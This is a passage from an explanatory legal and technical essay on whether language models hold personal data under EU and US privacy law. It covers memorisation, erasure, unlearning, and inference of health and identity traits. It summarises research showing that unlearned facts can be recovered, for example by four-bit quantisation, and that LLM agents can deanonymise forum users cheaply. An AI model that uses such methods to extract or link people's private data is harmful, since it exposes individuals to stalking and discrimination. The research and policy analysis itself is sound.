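The ruling is an imperfect fit for a model because the agency had hidden the names, whereas anyone who asks a chatbot for Dana's number already has her name. Holders of a model differ in their ability to extract the number.

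The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board adopted for consultation on July 7, 2026, turns the Court's approach into a method. The assessor first works out who might get hold of the data and what each of them could do with it, and then checks three criteria:

1. *No Record Isolation*: the data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person.
2. *No Linkage*: nobody can match the data with information about the same person from elsewhere.
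3. *No Inference*: nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but they need a closer look.

A model usually has no separate records to isolate, so the third criterion matters most, and the board mentions AI models under it. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests, and if it depends on the data in question and could not come from general knowledge or facts about the population. The draft gives the example of a bank that learns from an anonymous set of old loans which kinds of borrower tend to default, then uses this to assess a new applicant. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but that does not make the old loans personal data about the applicant.

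The board also describes a way to check whether a conclusion depends on a person's data. The check compares the supposedly anonymous result, in this case the trained model, with the result the same process would produce if everything about that person were removed from the original data. A conclusion that follows equally well from both results comes from what the process learned about people in general, while one that follows only from the first comes from that person's data.

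This is close to how researchers separate memorization from a lucky guess, and it gives a sensible result for Dana. A model trained without her club's newsletter would almost certainly fail to guess her number, so a model that reliably gives it holds information about her. A model that guesses her illness from posts that a neighbour pastes in would probably do as well without her in its training data, so that guess does not make its weights personal data about her. No developer will retrain a large model once for each person in its training data. The board partly allows for this, since an assessor can also trace how a conclusion arose or show that general knowledge would have supported it.

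### The developer, the company and the stranger

The developer has the weights and the training data, and can query the model as often as it likes. If the model gives Dana's number with any real probability, the developer can find this out, so the weights are personal data when the developer holds them. The board's rule for mixed data supports this conclusion. If a dataset is anonymous for most people but not all, a holder that does not separate the two parts must treat the whole dataset as personal data, and nobody can cleanly separate one person's details from a model's weights.

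Publishing the weights makes it harder for the developer to argue that the model is not personal data. The board notes that the Court assessed an EU press release partly from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, because journalists were among its readers. Anyone with a suitable computer can examine a published model. Under the draft, a holder must treat data as personal if it is reasonably likely to pass them to somebody who may be able to identify the people in them, even if the holder could not identify anybody itself.

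A company's position depends on whether it has a copy of the model it uses. A clinic that sends questions to a developer's online service never handles the weights, but it is responsible for its patients' details in the questions and for any personal data in the answers. A clinic that downloads an open model has the weights without the developer's filters. It could not rely on its staff not knowing how to extract training data, because the draft counts techniques it could hire somebody else to apply. Nor could it rely on having no motive, or on a licence that forbids extraction, since the board does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one.

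If the downloaded weights contain personal data, then under the 2024 opinion the clinic should have checked that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. Hamburg's position requires no such check. The two positions agree only when the model really is anonymous, because the EDPB accepts that the developer's earlier violation should not then affect the model's later use. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, which gives regulators a strong reason to doubt those claims.

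A stranger who types Dana's name into a chatbot is probably not a controller, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal activities. But the developer still has to consider what such people might do, and the draft also lists a person's partners, friends and neighbours, as well as cybercriminals. A stranger who knows only Dana's name would probably fail to extract her details, if the experiments with invented biographies are a guide. Somebody who has the lines before hers in the contact list has a better chance. The board also expects AI agents to make these techniques cheaper, so a model that counts as anonymous in 2026 may not a few years later, though its weights have not changed.

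Under this approach, Dana's rights over a copy of the model depend on who holds it, what else they have and what they could do with it, and she knows none of this. Hamburg's answer is worse for her but easier to predict.

### What the copyright courts decided

Copyright courts have faced a similar question, whether a model contains the works it was trained on, because keeping an unauthorized copy of a work can infringe copyright even if nobody reads it. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that the models contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction, even though they stored the words as probabilities and not as text. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the matches to be a coincidence.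 It also found that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because the exception allows copying for analysis but not memorizing the works. The judgment was open to appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled for Stability AI in a case Getty Images brought over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs that Stability had imported. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy need not be physical, but held that the model's weights did not store the photographs and never had.

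These rulings conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines. GEMA presented lyrics that the model had reproduced, while Getty did not argue that the model had stored its pictures. A claimant with the grainy near-duplicate of Ann Graham Lotz's photograph would have had better evidence of storage than Getty had.

The European Court of Justice may soon settle part of the matter for copyright. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian news publisher complains that Google's chatbot reproduced part of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether training a model to recognize patterns in language is an act of reproduction. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered an advisory opinion in November 2026, but the judges may decide otherwise.

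Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and A. Feder Cooper, who co-wrote the definition of memorization introduced earlier, favour a functional test for copyright. It depends mainly on whether people can get the work out of the model in practice and gives little weight to how the model encodes it. The test is close to the EDPB's approach and avoids the question of whether a probability is the same thing as a copy.

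Copyright rulings still don't settle the privacy question. Copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts, so a model that paraphrases Dana's posts may infringe nothing and still reveal her symptoms. Her phone number is not a literary work at all. A page of matching lyrics also rules out coincidence much more easily than a short email address does. A copy of a song is a copy whoever holds it, but after *SRB*, whether information is personal depends partly on the holder's ability to identify the person. The London decision also depended on the wording of a British statute about imported copies, which has no counterpart in the GDPR.

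The factual findings in the copyright cases apply to personal data more readily than the legal rulings do. If the Munich court is right that a model's weights can contain lyrics, it is hard to argue that splitting text into tokens always destroys its content. The London ruling supports Hamburg's position less than it seems to, because a model that stored none of Getty's photographs may still have stored other material.

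### California's definition

In 2024 California's legislature passed AB 1008, which took effect on January 1, 2025. It amended the state's privacy statute to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", giving as one example AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. Lawmakers thus took a position on whether a trained model can count as personal data while European regulators were still debating the question. Their position is hard to reconcile with the International Center for Law and Economics' argument that California law does not treat weights as personal information. The center can point out that the legislature wrote "systems" and not "models", and that a system includes its filters. A system whose filters reliably block every phone number might not be capable of outputting one.

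AB 1008 would probably do little for Dana even if she lived in California, because the state's privacy law does not cover information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. Her posts on an open forum fall within that exclusion, and the club's newsletter may too, since it is in an online archive. The GDPR has no such general exclusion. California's law is clearer than the GDPR about models, but for someone whose details came from the open web, its narrower coverage of personal information matters more.

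### A legal ground for the weights

Classifying a model's weights as personal data does not make them illegal under the GDPR, but the developer needs a legal ground, and most rely on legitimate interest. Privacy International doubted that legitimate interest could justify copying the web. The EDPB's 2024 opinion is more accommodating and lets a developer rely on this ground if it can show, among other things, that no less intrusive method would work. Regulators weighing people's expectations may consider whether those people know that their data are online.

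The GDPR has a stricter rule for health data, which prohibits processing them unless a listed exception applies. The European Court of Justice has held that one sensitive item can bring a whole collection under the prohibition if the collector cannot separate it from the rest. Applied literally, this could make it unlawful to scrape the open web. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another consultation draft from July, suggests that the prohibition may be limited for a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally, provided that it takes steps to avoid collecting such data and to keep them out of the model's answers. The board draws on an earlier case about search engines, in which the Court applied the prohibition only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities".

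Dana's posts would be a poor candidate for this exception, because a developer that scrapes a patients' forum can hardly call the health data incidental. The same draft recommends leaving out websites that by their nature contain certain types of data. If the final version keeps this advice, Dana's strongest complaint may be that the developer should have skipped the forum. She could make that complaint without proving that the weights retained anything.

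### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing both the definition of personal data and the legal ground. Its Digital Omnibus would have written a version of *SRB* into the GDPR, so that information is not personal for a holder who cannot reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The rule on later recipients would have helped companies that pass on open models, but it conflicts with the EDPB's view that a likely recipient's ability to identify people counts. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, arguing that it went beyond the Court's case law.

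The Council, which represents the member states' governments, left the definition unchanged in the position it agreed in October 2026. It accepted an article on legitimate interest as a ground for developing and operating AI. The Commission's draft of that article would require developers to protect people from the disclosure of data "residually retained" in a model and to give everyone an unconditional right to object. The Commission evidently did not share Hamburg's view that models retain no personal data.

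The Austrian group noyb objects that such an article gives AI a privilege, because a company could find it easier to justify using the same personal data in a model than in an ordinary database, although the GDPR is supposed to apply to every technology alike. Noyb also considers the right to object nearly useless, because people do not know which developers have their data and developers often cannot tell whose data they have. The Council defends the article on grounds of legal certainty. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, the EDPB has accepted that they may, and a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights.

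If the article only repeats what regulators already accept, noyb's worry is overstated, but the article also adds little certainty because it leaves the weighing, which is the hard part, to each case. It can help developers much only if judges and regulators read it as a reason to weigh in developers' favour, which is the privilege noyb describes. Its effect will probably depend on whether the final text includes firm safeguards, such as a duty to keep retained data out of a model's answers.

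The Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a single text and approve it. The EDPB can also revise its two drafts in response to comments. In the meantime, the GDPR's current definition applies, and a regulator examining a model can rely on the 2024 opinion and the *SRB* judgment.

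## Whether people can see, correct or erase what a model holds

If a model's weights do contain personal data, Dana could try to use her rights to access, correct or erase her phone number, or to object to its use. The developer normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complicated. Hamburg's regulator argued in 2024 that these rights do not apply to the model, but it may have since dropped that argument. According to the law professor Pesch, in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, two independent sources say that the regulator did so explicitly at a hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training.

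### What each right would require

A company with a customer database answers an access request by looking up the name and copying the record, but a language model has no such record. The developer could still search the training data for Dana's number and tell her which page it came from. However, it can check only the facts she supplies, and she wants to know what else is there.

A request about Dana's forum posts would be riskier. Under the GDPR, a company can refuse these requests when it cannot tell which data are the person's, unless the person supplies the missing details. Dana would have to reveal her pseudonym, and the developer would then know that the nurse with the phone number is also the patient on the forum.

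Correcting what a model holds about someone can also give it more accurate personal data. Suppose Dana changes her number, the phone company gives the old one to somebody else, and the model still gives it out as hers. A clerk could replace the number in a database, but no single weight in a model holds it, so the developer would have to train the model on the new number to make it answer correctly. The model would then hold her current number, which is not what she wanted. For a private person, the best correction is usually for the model to give no answer.

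The right to erasure applies, among other cases, when a company no longer needs the data or had no legal ground for using them. The developer can easily delete the newsletter from its training data, but that does not change a model already trained on it. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, concludes that the rights to correction and erasure "exist on paper, but become unenforceable in practice". The GDPR also excuses companies from informing people whose data they did not collect from them directly, if doing so would take disproportionate effort. Ruschemeier doubts that a developer can use this exemption if it knew before building the model that it could not answer individuals.

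An objection is most useful before training starts, when the developer can leave the person's data out. After the Irish regulator intervened in 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts for nearly a year. It improved its objection procedure before resuming, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). But Meta can notify its users, while Dana never had an account through which the developer that copied her newsletter could notify her. After training, complying with an objection requires the same thing as erasure and is just as hard.

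### Finding out which facts a model ties to a name

A developer cannot erase a fact from a model without knowing that the model has it. Most studies measure how much a model leaks overall, which does not help with one person's request. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, built a test for individuals. It takes a true statement, such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris," and makes 100 false versions by swapping in other birthplaces. It then scores each version by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, called N here, so less probable versions score higher.

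A model might prefer Paris only because the name sounds French. The test therefore repeats the measurement with invented names that look like the real one. At the setting Staufer used, the score for a person h and a value v comes down to:

score(h, v) = average N(similar names, v) − N(h, v)

The score is high when the model assigns the statement a much higher probability for the real person than for people with similar names. Staufer treats a fact as memorized if the true value scores higher than every false one.

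Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people listed in Wikidata, a public database, 100 with a large web presence and 100 with a small one. The test used five facts about each person (occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship), each in 11 wordings. On a strict count, which requires the model to get a fact right in every wording, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorized 38.8 per cent of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4 per cent of those about the others. If one successful wording is enough, the figure for the well-known people rises above 80 per cent. Staufer suggests that the looser count may be enough for the GDPR, where the test is what somebody could reasonably retrieve. The model Mistral Small had memorized nothing about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people.

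Even the lesser-known people have Wikidata entries, and Dana does not, so the rates are weak evidence about her. The tester also has to know the true answer in advance, so a developer could use such a test to confirm that its model connects Dana with the number she supplied, but not to list everything the model connects with her.

### Four ways to remove a fact

Retraining without the data is the surest way to erase it, but it takes so much computing that no developer would do it for one phone number. A developer can retrain less, but only if it split the training data into parts from the start, trained a separate model on each part and combined the models' answers. It then retrains only the models whose part included the number. More realistically, a developer can leave the number out of the next model and keep using the old one until then.

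Approximate unlearning changes the existing model. The developer prepares a "forget set", here the lines containing Dana's number, and a "retain set" of ordinary text that the model should still handle well. The developer then reverses the training adjustment on the forget set, making each digit less likely to follow Dana's name, and continues normal training on the retain set to limit the damage. The process stops when the model no longer produces the number but still performs well elsewhere. Nobody can prove that the result matches a model that never saw the newsletter.

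Fact editing is more targeted. Researchers give the model a sentence that calls for the fact, disrupt the model's internal calculations, and restore them one layer at a time to see which layers bring the answer back. They then change the weights in those layers so that the name leads to a different answer. This suits a fact with a correct replacement, but a number substituted for Dana's might belong to a stranger. An edit may also work for only some wordings of a prompt, as Nolte and colleagues found with GPT-J.

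A filter blocks or rewrites any answer that contains a listed item. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it can start working the same day. But to block Dana's number, the developer has to keep it on the list, so the developer still has a record of what she asked it to erase.

### Whether the fact comes back

Researchers have repeatedly recovered facts that a model was supposed to have lost. In 2023 Vaidehi Patil and colleagues edited facts out of GPT-J and got them back 38 per cent of the time, partly by reading the model's intermediate calculations. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the other facts.

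A 2025 experiment by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues is more worrying, because the information came back without an attack. They tested models that had unlearned news articles and books by methods meant to preserve the models' other abilities. On average the models kept 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge. When the researchers stored each weight in four bits, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid most of the change. Staufer found that storing weights in four bits made almost no difference to the facts that models had memorized about people, so the same step can undo a deletion while leaving memorized facts in place.

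The attacks of 2023 and 2024 relied largely on access to the model's weights, which ordinary ChatGPT users do not have. Unlearning may therefore be adequate for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but much less so for one that anyone can download.

Pesch notes that removing one person's data may also make the remaining data easier to extract, so if Dana's request succeeded, another member of the walking club might be more exposed. Pesch rejects developers' claim that removal is impossible, saying it is only laborious, but accepts that a filter may be adequate in some cases.

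### People who share a name

Filters cause trouble when they block names. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and restored it. But ChatGPT also stopped at several other names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection regulator.

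Such a filter protects the mayor but harms every other Brian Hood, as well as a teacher who has a student with that name. It also blocks true statements that the mayor would welcome, such as that he helped expose the bribery. A filter on Dana's phone number would do little harm of this kind, because hardly anyone else has a reason to ask for it, at least until the phone company gives the number to another customer.

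### What happened when people complained

When ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who founded noyb, he asked OpenAI to stop it. Fortune (2024) reported that, by his account, the company replied that this was impossible and did not disclose where the date came from. OpenAI could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would have suppressed everything else about him too. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes the company's explanation that accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

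OpenAI had a better excuse for not correcting the date than for not telling Schrems what data it held about him. The model may have invented the date, in which case there was no stored error to correct. But the company could have searched its training data for his name, and search engines run similar searches in a fraction of a second.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. ChatGPT was right that he has three sons and comes from Trondheim, but he has never faced a criminal charge. OpenAI sent him a template reply. In its complaint to Norway's regulator, noyb (2025) asked for an order that OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him, and suggested a fine.

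ChatGPT has since begun to search the web when asked who someone is, and it appears to have stopped producing the story. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Holmen and noyb still worry that the model retains it. The model more likely contained a few facts about him and many reports of other people's crimes, rather than the story itself, and it could combine them differently another time. Web search seems to have helped Holmen more than his request did, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce false claims about him again.

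Under the GDPR, one national regulator leads in cross-border cases, usually the one in the country where the company has its main European office. For OpenAI, that is the Irish regulator. In Holmen's case, noyb tried to avoid Ireland by complaining only about the American company, arguing that the Dublin office mainly handles sales. But the Irish regulator had become the lead by June 2025, according to noyb's case page, which lists the case as still pending about ten months after filing. Schrems's complaint also went to Ireland, and Analytics Insight reported that it was still unaddressed. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision since.

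The Irish regulator does resolve some complaints. In May 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) recorded the amicable settlement of a complaint about OpenAI that someone had made through the Dutch regulator 19 months earlier. A settlement may satisfy the person who complained, but it does not establish what other developers have to do.

### The Italian fine

Italy's regulator, the Garante (2024), went furthest, fining OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 after an inquiry that began with press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT. It found that the company had not identified a legal ground before training its models, had told people too little, had not reported a data breach and had not checked users' ages. None of the violations concerned a refusal to give access, correct an error or erase data.

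On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Dublin office in February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, and the court held that the Garante should have handed over the whole case at that point. The Garante had sent Ireland only the part it considered a continuing violation.

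Critics of the ruling argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that Ireland may have no power over violations that ended before OpenAI had an office there, in which case perhaps nobody can punish them. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take over the allegations. Its June account mentions no appeal by the Garante. The European Court of Justice may eventually have to decide who is right.

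The Garante had more success without a fine. Within weeks of its temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice and let people opt out of training, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Something similar may be happening in Canada. Four regulators there concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI had broken privacy laws, after an investigation that also covered accuracy (PPC Land, 2026). Dataconomy reports that the company promised to clarify within six months how users can contest what ChatGPT says.

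### The case against erasing

Erasure may also be a loss to everyone else. *The Right to Be Remembered* (Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy, 2025) proposes a collective right to a truthful and complete digital memory, and argues that in general-purpose models this right must take precedence over individuals' claims to erasure. It compares unlearning to a "lobotomy" on the repository of human knowledge. Readers can compare the sources a search engine lists, but they cannot see what a chatbot omitted from its single answer. People who left few traces online are the first to be left out.

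Their argument is strongest when the person requesting erasure has done something wrong. If a convicted fraudster could get the conviction removed from every leading model, many people who asked those models about the fraudster would never learn of it. But the GDPR already has exceptions for freedom of expression and historical research, and it does not protect the dead, whose records Zhavoronkov and colleagues particularly want to keep. Dana's mobile number has no historical value, and removing it from a model would leave the newsletter in its archive. Their demand for truthfulness supports Holmen, since an accurate record would not call him a murderer. They have a better point about accidental damage, because a company may find it cheaper to block a name than to weigh the public's interest in it.

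### Right, remedy or technology

Whether Dana has a legal right is the smallest of her problems. Most European regulators think the GDPR already lets her ask what a model holds about her, and demand that the data be erased if the developer had no legal ground for using it.

The technology is limited, but it can help a person who wants her number removed from a model. A developer can search for the number she supplies, test whether the model gives it out, block it the same day and leave it out of the next model. The developer cannot certify that the current weights no longer contain it, or retrieve copies of the weights that other people have downloaded.

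The largest gap is that nobody has settled whether these four steps are an adequate remedy. France's regulator accepted in 2025 that cost or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request about a model, which leaves each developer to judge its own difficulty first. A regulator could instead require the four steps, with a deadline for each, without a new legal right. To do so, it would have to decide a contested complaint, and the two best-known ones have been waiting in Ireland.

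Holmen's case is harder. A developer can block a false story once somebody reports it, but no known method guarantees that the model will not generate another about the same person.

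## Whether the law reaches what a model infers

Even if a developer removed the walking club's newsletter and all of Dana's forum posts from its model, someone could paste the posts into a chatbot, and the model could work out her illness by combining them with what it has learned about medicine. Rights over the contents of the weights would not help her. Her protection depends on how reliable such guesses are, and on whether the law treats a guess about her as information about her.

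### Inferring traits from text

In 2023, Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of models' ability to infer personal details from what people write. They took 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users from forums where people were likely to mention such details, and spent about 112 hours working out what they could of each user's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, job, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2 per cent of the time. Its first guesses were best on sex (97.8 per cent) and worst on income (62.5 per cent). The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times faster.

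These rates apply only to facts that a careful reader could infer. The researchers looked for eight facts about each of 520 people, or 4,160 in all, and were reasonably sure of only 1,066. None of the eight was an illness. Removing places, names, dates and similar details with a commercial tool reduced GPT-4's accuracy on location from about 86 to about 55 per cent. The models rarely refused the task. Google's refused 10.7 per cent of requests, Anthropic's 2.8 per cent and Meta's none.

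Newer studies compare a model's guesses with what people say about themselves. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described themselves and asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to guess each user's country, gender and age group. The model's F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalize both wrong guesses and missed cases, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

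The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It misidentified half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. An advertiser using this model would record accurate information about some people but false information about many others.

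Models can easily infer people's illnesses and states of mind when people talk about them. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* reports that a model's first guess about users' mental health conditions was correct in 94.9 per cent of 234 cases. Those conversations had already revealed something about the condition, so the model had little left to deduce.

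*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open models could predict teenagers' answers to questionnaires about their lives online from a month of their private Instagram messages. Eighty teenagers with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour donated their messages and filled in the questionnaires. Many predicted scores were close to the real ones, with a closeness measure of about 75 per cent on a questionnaire about feeling connected to other people. But on that questionnaire and four others, the predictions barely distinguished teenagers who scored high from those who scored low. A model can come close to everybody's score by always guessing near the average, which reveals nothing about any individual. The models did best at predicting how often the teenagers discussed mental health online, with a correlation of up to 0.38. They also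 tended to treat a friend's kind message as proof that the teenager felt supported.

Dana's posts resemble the easier case because she described her symptoms and treatment. The evidence that a model could diagnose someone who had mentioned neither is much weaker.

### Photographs and pseudonyms

In April 2025 ChatGPT users began uploading pictures of dim bars and street corners, and the chatbot often named the place correctly, as *Position* (2025) recounts. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested 13 models and found that most were better than non-expert humans at locating photographs. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested models on 525 ordinary pictures from around the world, without the location data that phones often embed. Models could usually infer a rough location from the general look of a scene, but needed small, distinctive details to infer a precise one. The researchers therefore built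 a defence that edits a few of those details so that models guess a plausible but wrong place.

Linking a pseudonym to a name is more dangerous for Dana, because only her username keeps her symptoms from being connected to her identity. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the link, the name and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

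In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They set the system to name an account only when it was very confident, so that 99 per cent of its answers were right. It still found 45.1 per cent of the matches. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1 per cent.

Lermen and colleagues accept that people who openly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people trying to hide. People who post more are also much easier to identify. When they matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, the system found 3.1 per cent of those who mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, but 48.1 per cent of those who mentioned ten or more. At the setting used in that test, nine in ten of the system's answers were right. Dana might be hard to find from a few posts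 about infusions, but probably not from years of posts about night shifts, walks and local roads.

### Guessing a user's age

Some companies already act on inferences. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics of their chats, the times of day they use it and the age of their account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Users it classifies as teenagers face content restrictions and see no advertisements, even if they gave an adult's date of birth. An adult can reverse this by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside firm, after which OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote in 2026 that the system had misclassified minors as adults in about 12 per cent of cases.

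This inference is meant to protect people, and a general ban would stop it. But to correct a wrong guess, the user has to hand over more accurate data. It is harder for someone to prove they don't have an illness than for an adult to prove their age, and for rare illnesses wrong guesses can easily outnumber right ones.

### Why most people flagged for a rare illness are healthy

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers and 2 per cent of them, or 200 people, have a certain condition. Its model flags 90 per cent of the people who have the condition and clears 90 per cent of those who do not. It therefore flags 180 of the 200 ill customers and 980 of the 9,800 healthy ones, so only about 16 per cent of the 1,160 people flagged have the condition. The insurer could truthfully call the model 90 per cent accurate, but if it charged everyone flagged a higher price, it would overcharge more than five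 healthy people for every ill one it found.

The rarer the condition, the larger the share of flagged people who don't have it. If it affected 0.3 per cent of customers, fewer than 3 per cent of the people flagged would have it. But distinctive evidence helps. Few healthy people have a hospital infusion every six months, so a guess about Dana is far more reliable than the insurer's average guess.

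The same arithmetic applies to linking accounts. Lermen and colleagues calculate precision, the share of the system's answers that are right, as follows:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match among the candidates. Of those accounts, T is the share that the system links to the right person and W is the share that it links to the wrong one. F is the share of accounts with no match for which the system still names somebody. When matches are rare, even a small F makes the precision low, so a careful attacker sets the system to name someone only when its confidence is very high. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find 9 per cent of the matches with 90 per cent precision.

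That estimate is fragile. It requires F to be about one in a million, but the researchers measured F on only 5,000 accounts without a match, which is too few to show that the rate is so low. They saw no false answers, and a single one would have reduced the precision to about 4 per cent.

### Whether an inference is personal data in Europe

The European Court of Justice first took a narrow view of what counts as personal data. In *YS* (2014), people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the internal memos in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants in the memos were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that applicants could not check the analysis for accuracy in the way they could check a date of birth, and that giving them access would serve openness in government more than privacy.

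Three years later the Court took a much wider view. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, wanted to see the script of an exam he had failed. In *Nowak* (2017) the Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. It said that "any information" includes opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. A company could cite *YS* to argue that "probably has multiple sclerosis" is only its own analysis, but that argument is weak after *Nowak*. The memo in *YS* also applied the law to a case, whereas the company's guess is a statement about Dana's body.

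*Nowak* also shows the limits of the right to correct personal data. The Court said that a candidate cannot use data protection law to replace wrong answers after the exam, because the script is meant to record what the candidate knew that day. A company could similarly argue that if its file gives Dana a 16 per cent chance of having an illness and she turns out to be healthy, the figure may still have been a sound estimate.

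Health data receive stricter protection, and the Court has extended that protection to data from which somebody could deduce a sensitive fact. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that *OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law requiring people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", for publication online. A partner's name can indicate a person's sexual orientation. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* reports that the Court held data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" to be special category data. In later cases the Court added that the protection applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, and that an order from an online pharmacy can count as health data even if the medicine is only probably for the buyer. The 980 healthy customers in the insurer's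 example would therefore be protected too.

Read literally, the *OT* ruling covers most people's collected posts, because models can now often infer something about a person's health, beliefs or sexuality from ordinary writing. Regulators could not treat all those posts as strictly as hospital files. They will probably concentrate on companies that draw such inferences, which is the situation that matters to Dana.

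### Scores and decisions

The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires it or a statute permits it. If the decision uses health data, the company needs explicit consent or a statute serving a substantial public interest.

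Companies used to avoid the rule on automated decisions by dividing the work. A credit bureau produced a score, and a bank relied on it to refuse a loan. The bureau could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank did not know how the score had been calculated. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit bureau, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

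The Court then considered what a person may learn about such a decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had turned away a customer after Dun & Bradstreet's software rated her credit as too poor. *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the Court's summary, reports that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The Court held that handing over a formula is not enough, and that it may help to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

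This works well for a score built from a few known factors. A language model that has read hundreds of posts can also explain its guess fluently, but the explanation may not give the real reason, and nobody has tested whether a regulator would accept such an explanation.

### State laws in the United States

California's privacy statute counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or predispositions. Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded in a 2022 opinion that consumers who request their information are entitled to inferences the business drew itself, unless it can show that an exception applies. He said this holds even if the inference rests on public records that the statute exempts. This would help Dana, since the same exemption probably covers her posts on an open forum. But the opinion does not bind courts.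 And California's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, so Dana could see the inference but not have it deleted.

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company derives from other data with an algorithm, and it counts inferring such information as collecting it. A company generally needs a person's consent to do this unless the inference is necessary for something the person asked for, and people can sue over violations. But the act excludes information lawfully made available to the general public, and it is unclear whether that exclusion covers a diagnosis inferred from public posts.

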